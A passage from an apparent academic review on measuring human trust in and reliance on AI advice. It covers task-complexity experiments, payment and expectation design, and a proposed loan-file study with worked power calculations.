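Defenders of questionnaires can reply that the weak correlations reflect how trust is measured more than trust itself. They can argue, for example, that the questions are too general, because someone's view of AI as a whole may tell us little about what she will do with one prediction about one student. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) supports this, reporting that in earlier studies people's general tendency to trust didn't predict their reliance on AI. Its own experiment asks people how much they trust the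 assistant after each problem and tests whether the answer predicts switching on the next one, so trust is measured before the behavior it is meant to predict. Spillner and colleagues asked about trust only at the end, when participants might have reported more trust because they had noticed themselves agreeing with the AI.

The other version concerns noise, and it is stronger than it may seem. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, each person's agreement rate rests on only 15 decisions. Imagine that all the participants had exactly the same tendency to accept the AI's predictions, 73.3 per cent for every student. Luck alone would still make their agreement rates differ, with a standard deviation of

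$$\sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{15}} \approx 0.114$$

or 11.4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. On this rough calculation, lasting differences between people explain only about a sixth of the variance in agreement, since (0.125² − 0.114²) ÷ 0.125² ≈ 0.17. Even a perfect measure of trust could then be expected to correlate with the agreement rate at no more than √0.17, or about 0.4.

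The real ceiling is probably higher, because some students were easier to predict than others, which leaves less room for luck. If acceptance varied from student to student with a standard deviation of 20 points, the ceiling would be about 0.6. A correlation of 0.25 looks much less weak against a ceiling of 0.4 or 0.6 than against 1. Spillner and colleagues compare it with 0.5 or 0.7, the usual standards for two measures of the same thing, but 15 decisions per person may be too few to reach them. The agreement rate and the switch rate did correlate at 0.70, but the same luck affects both, since every switch to the AI's answer also counts as agreement.

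The correlation of 0.25 is poor evidence that trust and reliance are different things, because random error pulls correlations towards zero. Cases that random error can't explain are better evidence. People who knew their task well trusted the AI more and followed it less, and random error doesn't reliably reverse a correlation. Random error also can't explain why a loan officer with no trust in the system approves every loan it recommends when her bank requires it. Her attitude and behaviour would still differ if a longer test and a better questionnaire measured them more exactly.

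## What experiments on task complexity have found

Until recently, few researchers tested whether people trust an AI system more, or follow it more often, when the task gets harder. Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 127 papers and named only three whose task design took complexity into account.

### How complex the usual tasks are

The survey covers experiments that appeared in human-computer interaction venues between January 2019 and August 2022. Salimzadeh and colleagues had to invent some rules to score the tasks on Wood's three kinds of complexity. The AI's prediction, its uncertainty score and its record of past performance each count as one cue. An explanation that highlights the most important facts adds one cue, and an explanation of what would have to change to reverse the prediction adds two. Each case a participant decides adds at least one step to the coordinative score. Dynamic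 complexity is above zero if cues or steps can change during the task, for example because participants choose whether to ask for the AI's recommendation.

The average task had 6.9 cues. About 34 per cent of tasks had fewer than five, 40 per cent had between five and nine, and 26 per cent had more. The highest score, 132, was for a study that asked people to predict both loan repayment and reoffending from 18 variables and a set of scatter plots. The average task had 25 steps, but one study's task had 420 because it asked 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory. Ninety-five per cent of tasks scored between 0 and 2 for dynamic complexity.

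The component scores are easy to interpret, but the coordinative and dynamic scores are harder. Each case counts as a step, so the coordinative score mostly reflects the number of cases in a session. A loan officer who glances at 50 easy files gets a higher score than a colleague who spends all day valuing one patent. The dynamic score can also jump because of combinations that participants don't have to try. If they can alter seven facts about a defendant and see how the AI's prediction responds, the rules give a score of 2⁷ − 1 − 7 = 120.

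The survey is still useful because it shows that tasks with the same name can differ greatly in complexity. Predicting whether someone will reoffend involved 8 cues in one study and 132 in another. Researchers often took their cues from whatever dataset was available and set the number of cases to suit their budget.

The three papers that considered complexity disagree. Salimzadeh and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found people and AI did worse together when people could see more features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who saw more features had more trouble spotting the AI's errors. Tolmeijer and colleagues had people look for a house that met either three or five requirements. They found that the number of requirements had no effect on performance and attributed this to learning during the experiment. These results concern how well people did, which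 is weak evidence of how much they trusted the AI.

### Planning trips

In *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2024), Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju followed their survey with an experiment that measured both trust and reliance. They asked 258 people to plan trips with advice from a simulated AI. Salimzadeh's doctoral thesis, *Living in the Age of AI* (2024), includes the same study and a follow-up with pairs of people.

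Each participant planned three trips. For each one, they looked at a map, chose a route to keep both time and cost down, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on two of the three trips, whatever the difficulty, and its one mistake came at a random point. Participants earned £8 an hour, plus 20p for each right answer.

Complexity meant the number of constraints, such as traffic and weather, that a participant had to consider, which was four, eight or twelve. The researchers varied uncertainty separately. Half the participants planned a trip to take immediately and saw exact values. The other half planned a trip for two weeks later and saw ranges or probabilities, such as a high chance of congestion in the rush hour. Each participant was in one of the six resulting groups.

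*Trust.* After the third trip, participants used five-point scales to rate the AI's reliability and predictability, its developers' intentions and their overall trust in it. The researchers had predicted more trust on harder and less certain trips, but neither complexity nor uncertainty changed the ratings significantly. Salimzadeh concludes that trust is "orthogonal" to both. That is a bit strong, because the sample was chosen to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one. Participants also had no easy trip to compare with a hard one.

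Trust ratings can vary with the kind of task when people can compare tasks. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) asked 280 Italians to imagine using six AI systems and rate their trust in each. They trusted AI most for insurance, less for medicine and least for personal relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate content. The study didn't vary complexity, but its design would suit one that did.

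*Reliance.* The trip-planners' behaviour did change with complexity.

| | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final choices that were right | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Final choices that matched the AI's | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| Switched to the AI's route after disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Corrected a wrong first choice when the AI was right | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| Kept a right first choice when the AI was wrong | 64% | 34% | 38% |

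When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its route almost twice as often with twelve constraints as with four. Yet their final choices matched the AI's no more often, probably because they disagreed with it more at first. With four constraints, people switched in 18 per cent of disagreements and 38 per cent of final choices still differed from the AI's, so they must have disagreed at first on about 46 per cent of trips (0.38 ÷ 0.82). The same calculation gives about 62 per cent with eight constraints and 68 per cent with twelve. These estimates are approximate because they use group averages and assume that nobody abandoned a route they shared with the AI. A researcher who recorded only final agreement would have found no effect of complexity on reliance.

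A participant who always copied the AI would have got 67 per cent of the trips right. Participants did better than that with four constraints, so they must have caught some of its mistakes, but they did worse with eight or twelve.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. Each participant saw only one wrong recommendation, so each scored either 0 or 1. Participants whose own first choice was also wrong had no right answer to keep. If they were counted as zeros, part of the fall from 64 to 38 per cent reflects worse first choices on harder trips, not a greater readiness to give up good ones.

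Uncertainty had similar effects. People who planned for two weeks ahead switched in 31 per cent of disagreements, against 22 per cent for those who planned for the same day, and made fewer right choices (60 against 72 per cent). The effect of uncertainty also depended on the number of constraints. With four or eight, it made people worse at settling disagreements with the AI, but with twelve, it made them better. Salimzadeh suggests that people facing the hardest trips felt the task was beyond them and left the decision to the AI, which brought their accuracy closer to the AI's. If so, they improved because they stopped replacing good advice with worse ideas of their own, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

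In the follow-up, 256 people planned trips in pairs, with either few or many constraints and either exact or uncertain information. Pairs with harder or less certain trips were less accurate and disagreed with the AI more. In the first experiment, by contrast, individuals switched to the AI's advice more often on harder trips. The two results may reflect the same pattern at different stages, because individuals probably also disagreed with the AI more at first. The advice helped pairs most on complex trips, which Salimzadeh attributes to pairs combining it with their own judgement.

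### Security advice that people couldn't judge

Lit and colleagues followed the interviewees in calling a task complex if the person can't judge the AI's answer. Their 15 participants, none of them security professionals, set up a laptop for working from home with a chatbot's help. They first chose a password, then dealt with the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock in varying orders. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with one they had trained to give bad advice, such as using a three-letter password or running two antivirus programs at once.

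After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were, from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 1 or 2 as distrust and a 4 or 5 as trust. When a participant gave a 3, they used what the participant had said and done to classify the response. This is understandable with so few people, but it means that for some participants, whether they followed the advice helped determine whether they were counted as trusting it.

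Participants understood firewalls and antivirus software least. On those topics, the share who trusted the chatbot didn't depend much on whether its advice was good.

| Topic | Trusted the good chatbot | Trusted the bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Antivirus | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Password | 9 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Encryption | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| Screen lock | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |

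The gap between the two chatbots was 25 to 33 percentage points on the first two topics, but 60 or more on passwords and encryption. The screen lock is an exception, partly because even the good chatbot gave some strange advice, such as leaving the screen unlocked for up to 45 minutes. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that complexity in this sense might have less effect on how much people trust advice than on whether they trust good advice more than bad.

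Some participants judged the chatbot by the parts they could check. They trusted it more when it correctly told them where to find a Windows setting, even if its advice on what to choose was bad, and less when its directions didn't match the screen. Similarly, a loan officer might trust a system's forecasts because it always gets the applicant's address right.

Trust and behaviour also diverged. Participants followed bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks, and several did so after saying that they doubted it.

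### Less time instead of more information

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* treats time pressure as a form of task difficulty. Its military participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch an attack. The information they had to weigh, such as the presence of enemies and the risk to civilians, was equally complex, in Wood's sense, in both conditions.

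van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, varied the time as well as the quality of the advice. Seventy-four people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human expert that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. When people had enough time, they tended to reject the poor AI's advice. Time pressure weakened this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on the good AI. With human advisers, pressure increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate.

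Less time mainly stopped people from rejecting a poor adviser, rather than making them more obedient in general. This may be because they needed time to notice how often it was wrong.

### Using AI for easy tasks

Most of these experiments give everyone advice, but *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) lets people choose whether to get it. In its third study, 592 people first did easy or difficult versions of short tasks, with AI or on their own, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. All five groups then did two easy tasks and could use AI for help. This design separates the difficulty of the current task from that of the earlier ones, which the trip experiment couldn't do.

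The paper's general finding is that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. If so, an officer might believe the system saves effort and use it even on a file she could easily decide herself. Her use of it would then be weak evidence that the task was hard or that she trusted the system.

### Writing tasks of known complexity

Experiments would be easier to compare if researchers could choose tasks from a shared set with complexity scores. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam) describes a way to build one. Language models write simple, moderate and complex decision scenarios in a fixed format, in areas such as planning and communication. A program rejects badly formed scenarios and scores the rest using four theories of complexity, including Wood's. It adds the four scores and labels a scenario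 simple if the total is below 20, complex if it is above 50, and moderate in between.

Doleh and colleagues' final set contained 4,238 scenarios. Those that the models had written to be complex scored much higher than the simple ones, and the intended level accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores. Five language models acting as judges agreed almost perfectly on 44 scenarios that they all rated, but judges that learned from similar text could easily share the same mistakes. No people took part, so the study does not show whether a person would find the high-scoring scenarios harder.

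The length of the scenarios is a bigger problem. Even among scenarios written for the same complexity level, longer texts scored higher (r = 0.86), so length accounted for about three quarters of the remaining variation. If a study using these scenarios found that people trusted AI more on the complex ones, the cause could be fatigue from reading. Only about 8 per cent of the variation in total scores came from the part based on Wood's theory, which most closely matches the trip experiment's count of constraints. The total also includes uncertainty, which the trip experiment kept separate because it can have effects of its own.

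The complexity scores correlated positively with the number of features by one measure (0.64) and negatively by another that uses only rank order (−0.37). This suggests that a few extreme scenarios account for the positive correlation, though Doleh and colleagues count the result as support for their method. The method may be convenient for drafting an experiment's tasks, but researchers would have to make the tasks equal in length and test them on people before relying on the labels.

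### Whether "complexity" means the same thing

There are at least three possible reasons the results conflict. One is that the researchers varied different things. For example, planning a trip with twelve constraints involves too many facts, firewall advice requires knowledge that most people lack, and a four-second limit leaves no time to use facts or knowledge.

This explains some of the differences. More time would probably help with the trip and the drone, but it wouldn't help someone who has never heard of a port. It may also explain why time pressure affected the response to poor advice in particular, since people need time to catch errors they are capable of catching. But different meanings can't explain why reliance rose with complexity in the trip experiment while trust stayed the same, because the same people did the same tasks.

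### Losing confidence in one's own answer

Self-confidence explains that split better. Someone weighing twelve constraints may have no higher opinion of the AI than someone weighing four, but less confidence in her own choice. Switching then makes sense even if her opinion of the AI hasn't changed, as the model by Wisniewski and colleagues predicts.

Other experiments support the link between self-confidence and reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, so someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37 per cent chance if she were one point more confident. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right,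 so the effect wasn't due only to confident people being right more often. *Algorithm, expert, or both?* found that each extra point of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the chance of changing a decision by about half a percentage point.

These are correlations, and Salimzadeh inferred that harder trips lowered people's confidence because they switched more, but didn't ask them how confident they were. People may instead have been just as confident in their own routes but unwilling to make the effort of checking them again. On the most complex trips, they usually decided within about twenty seconds of seeing the AI's advice, without going back over the information. Asking for a confidence rating after the first choice would help to separate the two explanations. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers seldom connect their measures of reliance with task difficulty and people's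 expertise.

### When the AI is worse on hard cases

The third possible cause is the AI's accuracy. A bank's system was probably trained on thousands of salaried applicants and only a few oven inventors, so it may be less accurate on the files that officers find hardest. If officers trusted it less on those files, they might be reacting to its mistakes rather than to the difficulty of the task.

This can't explain the trip experiment, where the AI was right two times in three at every level. But fixing the accuracy meant that people with easy trips also got one wrong recommendation, which they could catch, and catching it should lower their trust. People with hard trips were less able to catch the mistake but disagreed with the AI more often, and some may have blamed it for the disagreement. If the two effects were about equal, trust would look the same at every level. The experiment could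 have tested this by asking participants how many of the three recommendations they thought were right.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people trusted misleading AI explanations less on easy tasks than on hard ones. Lit and colleagues' participants were likewise quicker to doubt bad advice on encryption than on antivirus software. These results suggest that people may trust AI more on harder tasks mainly when it is wrong, because they notice its mistakes on easy tasks.

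### What an effect on trust would show

If a larger version of the trip experiment found higher trust ratings on hard trips than on easy ones, complexity would be a factor in trust but not a prerequisite, because people with easy trips would still report some trust.

The null result doesn't refute the prerequisite either, because all three levels may have been difficult enough to meet it. Even the easiest trips had four constraints, and people got about one in five of those trips wrong after seeing the AI's advice. They couldn't see the answer at a glance from the map, as a loan officer can with the easiest files.

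The closest thing to a simple task in these experiments is choosing a password. Lit and colleagues could classify nine people's responses to the good chatbot's password advice, and all nine counted as trusting it, although most people know roughly what a good password looks like. Someone who thinks trust requires a complex task can reply that these nine knew less about passwords than they thought. Two of the five people who received the bad password advice trusted it too, which gives this reply some support.

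## How the definition changes the design of an experiment

The bank that added a written explanation to each recommendation never learned whether its loan officers trust the system more, because one team collected only ratings and the other counted only decisions. Suppose a researcher starts again by recruiting people to decide 30 old loan applications whose outcomes the bank knows. Everyone sees an AI system's recommendations, and half also see the explanations.

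The first guideline in the 2021 review by Vereschak and colleagues is that researchers should define trust in their papers, because the definition determines the protocol. A researcher who defines trust as an attitude in the three-element sense has to give participants something to lose, make sure they expect the system to help, and ask them about their attitude. If she follows Wisniewski and colleagues and defines trust as an intention, she must also ask how well participants think they would do without the system. If she defines it as behaviour, she could drop the questionnaire but would have to rule out every other cause of the behaviour. The protocol below uses the first definition.

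She must also decide who plays the officer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Johnson (2025, *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*) points out that studies with experts are costly and hard to generalise, and proposes a framework for testing collaboration with AI in large online studies. Novices are a reasonable choice for a first test of explanations, but they know nothing about bakeries, so they may have to trust a recommendation that an experienced officer could judge at a glance.

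### Something to lose

Researchers usually create stakes with money. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that paid online participants make with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount.

Many bonus rules leave participants with little to lose by trusting the system. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65 per cent of the decisions right. If the bank's system were right 70 per cent of the time, a participant could earn that bonus by copying every recommendation. Another study paid 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. Someone who tossed a coin on every yes-or-no question would gain 1.5 cents a question on average.

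For the loan study, the researcher could pay everyone a guaranteed £6 and credit them with a further £4 at the start. Each wrong decision would cost 40p until the £4 is gone. If the system is right on 21 of the 30 files, a participant who always copies it makes nine mistakes and loses £3.60. Kaur and colleagues suggest that penalties might motivate people because people tend to feel losses more than gains, but they also ask whether penalties are ethical. The guaranteed £6 partly addresses that concern.

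The researcher should then check that participants understand the payment rule. Only five of the 97 papers discussed how researchers had explained the payment to participants. In one of them, a test before the task included a question about it. In the loan study, she could ask participants what happens to the bonus if the system wrongly recommends refusal and they agree. She should also pay what she promised. In another study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a bonus and then paid everyone. People who take part in many online studies may learn from this to ignore such rules.

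Participants can understand a payment rule and still not care about it. Johnson's question about the importance of the diagnoses may have left no room for a difference to show. A better question is how much losing the £4 would bother participants, from 0 to 100. An open question about what they could lose if the system is wrong would also identify people who feel they have nothing at stake, as some users of the bird app did in the study by Kim and colleagues.

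The researcher should ask these questions before the first file, and separately from questions about how likely the system is to fail. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, people given high-risk information about an automated car trusted it less than a control group did (p = .017). But when the car made errors, perceived risk rose more in the control group. Answers to a question about "risk" at the end of a study therefore partly reflect the errors that people have just seen.

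If the stakes exist only in a story, such as one about a bank that will collapse after too many bad loans, Vereschak and colleagues advise the researcher to assess how realistically participants are likely to behave, for example by measuring how immersed they feel. If nothing is at stake, or if participants say they felt that nothing was at stake, she can report their confidence in the system but not their trust. If the stakes don't change the trust ratings, participants may still have felt them. Kaur and colleagues describe one experiment in which the amount of money at stake had no effect on trust and another in which rewards affected overreliance.

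### Reasons to expect help

Vereschak and colleagues advise researchers to control participants' initial expectations of the system. They found three ways to do this. Some researchers tell participants how accurate the system is, or describe it as reliable or experienced. Others make the first recommendation, or the first few, free of errors. The third way is to keep the system's accuracy above a minimum, which Vereschak and colleagues put at 60 to 70 per cent based on three earlier studies. They suggest that a study below that level is more likely to be about distrust. They add that the minimum depends on the context, and that even 80 per cent would be too low in medicine.

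The *accuracy floor* is a useful warning, but it can mislead if researchers apply it mechanically. If 80 per cent of the bank's old applicants repaid, a system that approved everyone would be right 80 per cent of the time and would pass. The researcher can prevent this by choosing 15 applicants who repaid and 15 who didn't, so that approving everyone is right only half the time. The floor should also depend on how well people do alone. If novices get 60 per cent of these files right in a pilot study, a system that is right 70 per cent of the time can help them. If they get 80 per cent right, they have little reason to expect help from it, except on files they find hard.

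Meeting the floor doesn't guarantee positive expectations either. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post, from 0 to 100 per cent, after seeing an algorithm's score for each. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 points too low. After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm. Average trust was 2.97 out of 5 for the accurate scores and 2.53 for the inaccurate ones. Even after the accurate block, the average answer to whether the algorithm's outputs were accurate was 2.72, below the middle of the scale. Many participants may never have had positive expectations of the algorithm, even when its scores were accurate.

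The inaccurate scores also surprised people more, and this surprise statistically accounted for the whole difference in trust. Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that errors reduce trust by violating expectations. However, they measured surprise by asking whether the algorithm "returned a value that I expected", and a participant who expected a bad algorithm could say yes to a bad score. They acknowledge that they didn't measure expectations before people used the system. In the loan study, the researcher can ask participants before the first file how many of the 30 recommendations they think will be right and how many files they would get right alone. She can repeat the first question at the end.

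Newer evidence also qualifies the advice to start an experiment without AI errors. The 2021 review gave this advice because the effect of an early mistake seemed unlikely to fade, though it also noted that a late mistake can distort people's ratings. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people saw 14 images that an AI had classified as dangerous or harmless for the military or for children on social media. The AI made either no mistakes or one, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

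Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. One participant whose AI got the first image wrong described it as going from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". On average, however, trust was only slightly higher after a first mistake than after a last one (3.11 against 3.01), and the severe last mistake clearly lowered trust only in the military version. Early errors may do less lasting damage to trust than the review assumed, at least when the AI does well afterwards.

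For the loan study, the simplest solution is to put the nine wrong recommendations in the same places for both groups and avoid a run of correct ones at either end. Any effect of timing will then be much the same with and without explanations. Participants who see ten correct recommendations in a row at the start may also expect near perfection and be more surprised by the first error than real loan officers would be.

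The researcher can tell participants truthfully that the system is right about seven times in ten. If the bank wants to know how officers feel about its actual system, she shouldn't raise their expectations, since the review warns that priming would bias the evaluation. If she neither sets nor measures expectations, she can't tell whether a low rating means distrust or just that the participant had no reason yet to expect anything.

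### Attitude and behaviour side by side

The researcher also needs a questionnaire, and Vereschak and colleagues recommend an established one that covers both vulnerability and positive expectations. Of the 32 papers in their sample that used questionnaires with several questions, 19 had changed the original without testing whether the new version still worked. Vereschak and colleagues also recommend reporting statistics on how consistently the statements measure what they should.

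Later studies suggest that researchers who use the scale by Jian and colleagues should report trust and distrust separately and leave the statement about harm out of the trust score. The scale's statements should name what participants are judging, such as "the system's recommendations on these loans". Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that their question about trusting "the algorithm" didn't distinguish the system from the score that people had just seen.

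Participants should answer the questionnaire twice, once after the instructions and a few practice files, and again after the 30 files. Only 5 of the 55 studies with questionnaires in the 2021 review did this, while 22 asked only afterwards. A participant who distrusts all software may score low at the end even if the explanations improved her opinion, and the first questionnaire lets the researcher account for this.

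The review recommends the term "trust-related behavioral measures" for records of what people do, and advises researchers to calculate these measures relative to the system's performance. The loan study should therefore report how often participants accepted correct recommendations and how often they accepted incorrect ones, separately from the questionnaire results. The researcher also has to choose between showing the recommendation with the file, as the bank does, and asking participants to decide before they see it. An initial decision makes it possible to see when participants change their minds, but asking for one may increase overreliance.

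Hunsicker and colleagues' results show why the bank needs both kinds of measure. When the algorithm's scores were too low, people who saw an explanation stayed closer to them than people who didn't (p = .003). But trust ratings were almost unrelated to whether people saw explanations (r = −0.04). A team that recorded only the behaviour might have reported that explanations increase trust, when the explanations had mainly made bad advice more influential.

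### Which word fits which measurement

The table applies the three-element account to what a study might have measured.

| What the researcher measured | Word the paper may use |
|---|---|
| Answers on a trust scale from people who felt they could lose something and expected the system to help | Trust |
| Answers on a trust scale from people with nothing at stake who expected the system to do well | Confidence in the system |
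| Answers on a trust scale about a story, with no check on what people felt was at stake | Stated trust in an imagined situation |
| An expectation that the system will fail or do harm | Distrust |
| No expectation of either help or harm | Lack of trust |
| Ratings of the system's accuracy, honesty or other qualities | Perceived trustworthiness |
| The system's actual error rate | Trustworthiness, as far as accuracy goes |
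| Willingness to let the system decide a file | Trust as an intention, with the definition stated |
| How often final decisions matched the recommendations | Agreement |
| How often people switched to a recommendation after disagreeing with it | Compliance |
| Whether people left files to the system without examining them | Reliance |

A paper that follows another account may use different terms if it says so. Using "reliance" for all of the last three rows does little harm if the paper states what the researcher counted.

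### An experiment on complexity

The same care could help test the proposal Vereschak and colleagues made after their 2024 interviews, that trust requires a complex task. None of the experiments on complexity described so far varied how hard an answer is to find separately from how hard it is to check. The following design does, and it also varies the stakes. It is a new proposal that nobody has tried.

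Each participant answers 20 questions of one kind about loan files, after seeing the system's answer to each.

- *Easy to solve and easy to check.* Are the applicant's savings larger than the loan? Both figures are on the screen.
- *Hard to solve but easy to check.* On which page of a 40-page bank statement is the one missed payment? The system names a page, and the participant can turn to it.
- *Easy to solve but hard to check.* Was the applicant's account at another bank overdrawn on 3 March? The participant has no access to that account.
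- *Hard to solve and hard to check.* Did this baker repay his loan? The participant has twelve figures to go on.

"Easy to solve" here has Wood's meaning, so the third kind of question counts as easy although the participant can't solve it at all.

The system is right on 14 of the 20 questions in every group, and participants know that it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Half the people in each group start with £4 and lose 40p for each wrong answer. The other half get a fixed payment and play for worthless points. Everyone can accept the system's answer, give their own, or pay 12p (or 12 points) for a colleague to find the right one. Someone who believes that the system is right 70 per cent of the time expects to lose 0.3 × 40p = 12p by accepting its answer, the same amount as she would pay the colleague. People should accept the answer if they trust the system more than this and pay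 if they trust it less. Without the option to pay, nearly everyone would accept answers that they couldn't judge.

Participants fill in the trust questionnaire after five practice questions and before the 20 that count. Within each of the eight groups, the researcher then calculates the correlation between participants' trust scores and the share of the system's answers they accept, a proxy for reliance.

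### What each position predicts

No account of trust specifies exactly how strongly ratings on a trust questionnaire should predict behaviour. Deriving predictions requires assuming that these ratings predict reliance poorly where trust can't exist. The table uses a correlation of 0.4 for a real link and 0.1 for a negligible one, and covers the four groups with money at stake.

| Kind of question | Trust needs a task that is hard to solve | Trust needs advice that is hard to check | Stakes and positive expectations are enough |
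|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to solve, easy to check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hard to solve, easy to check | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Easy to solve, hard to check | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hard to solve, hard to check | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second column follows from reading task complexity literally as a prerequisite for trust. The third is closer to what the interviewees described. It also follows from the strict reading of vulnerability, where a person is vulnerable only if her loss depends on the system. The fourth follows from the loose reading, where a risky decision is enough to make her vulnerable. All three predict a correlation of 0.1 in the four groups without stakes. Someone who thinks trust doesn't need stakes, as the definition by Everett and colleagues allows, would expect 0.4 there too. If complexity only affects trust and isn't a prerequisite, the correlations might rise gradually with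 difficulty but wouldn't vanish on easy questions.

The two middle rows matter most because the predictions in the second and third columns are opposite there. A researcher with little money could run only those two groups, with stakes, and should also record whether people turn to the page the system names. People who accept its answer without looking leave it unchecked, even if checking would have been easy.

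### When everyone behaves the same way

The easiest questions can produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. If both figures are on the screen, nearly everyone will accept the system's 14 right answers and correct its 6 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates will all be close to 70 per cent, and with so little variation, the correlation between trust scores and acceptance will be near zero whether or not people trust the system.

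Suppose the true correlation between trust and people's lasting tendency to accept the system's answers is 0.5 in two groups. In one group, lasting differences between people explain 64 per cent of the variance in acceptance and luck explains the rest, so the researcher would expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. In the other group, which gets easy questions, lasting differences explain only 5 per cent, so she would expect 0.5 × √0.05 ≈ 0.11. These are almost exactly the figures expected under the prerequisite, although the link is equally strong in both groups.

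The researcher can guard against this by estimating, for each group, how much of the variance in acceptance comes from lasting differences between people, for example by comparing each person's acceptance on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. She can also use a pilot study to find easy questions that people sometimes get wrong when they hurry. In the experiment, she can let participants leave as soon as they finish, so that some are tempted to accept the AI's answers without looking.

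The experiment can also include an extra group that answers the easy questions with a system they know is right only half the time. If this group accepts fewer of the system's answers, behaviour on the easy questions can vary, so a missing link between trust and behaviour is stronger evidence for a prerequisite. If acceptance stays the same, the results from the easy questions can't count as evidence for one.

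### How many people it needs

The sample size depends on the difference between correlations that the researcher wants to detect. Correlations can't go above 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided when they are large. Fisher's transformation corrects for this by turning a correlation *r* into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

For a correlation of 0.4, *z* = ½ ln(1.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.424. For 0.1, *z* = ½ ln(1.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.100. The difference is about 0.323.

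In a group of *n* people, the variance of *z* is about 1 ÷ (*n* − 3), so the difference between two separate groups has a variance of 2 ÷ (*n* − 3). A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting one, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors away from zero, or 2.80 in total. This gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.323}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 153$$

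people in each group. The two most informative groups would need about 306 people, and all eight would need 1,224. The median study in the 2021 review had 48 participants. Split into two groups of 24, they would give the researcher only about an 18 per cent chance of telling the two correlations apart.

The figure of 0.4 is a reasonable guess. In the study by Hunsicker and colleagues, people who trusted the algorithm more kept their ratings closer to its scores, with a correlation of about −0.5 between trust and distance. However, they rated their trust immediately after each decision, which may have strengthened the link. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25. If a real link were that weak, distinguishing it from a correlation of 0.1 would take about 656 people per group.

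These numbers cover a single comparison between two groups. A researcher who makes several needs a stricter test and more people. She also can't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two correlations are equal. Even if two groups of 153 gave the same correlation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.23 either side of zero on the *z* scale. That interval excludes the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 but includes some smaller ones.

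### What the design can't settle

The assumption behind the predictions is the weakest point. A defender of the prerequisite could say that people answering easy questions have confidence in the system rather than trust, and that confidence predicts reliance equally well. A correlation of 0.4 on those questions wouldn't refute this. But the defender would then have to say what result would count against the prerequisite, and could no longer claim that it makes a practical difference to how people use AI.

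The four kinds of question also differ in more than difficulty. Searching a bank statement is more boring than predicting whether a baker will repay, and people may have different views about what AI does well. The researcher could reduce this problem by using several tasks of each kind, from hiring or medicine as well as lending, and checking whether the pattern holds. She should also ask participants how sure they are of their own answers, to separate the effect of low self-confidence from the effect of trust.

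The design also leaves out decision subjects. Loan applicants, for example, have no recommendation to accept or reject, so a test with them would need to measure another behaviour, such as whether they choose a bank that uses the system over one that doesn't.
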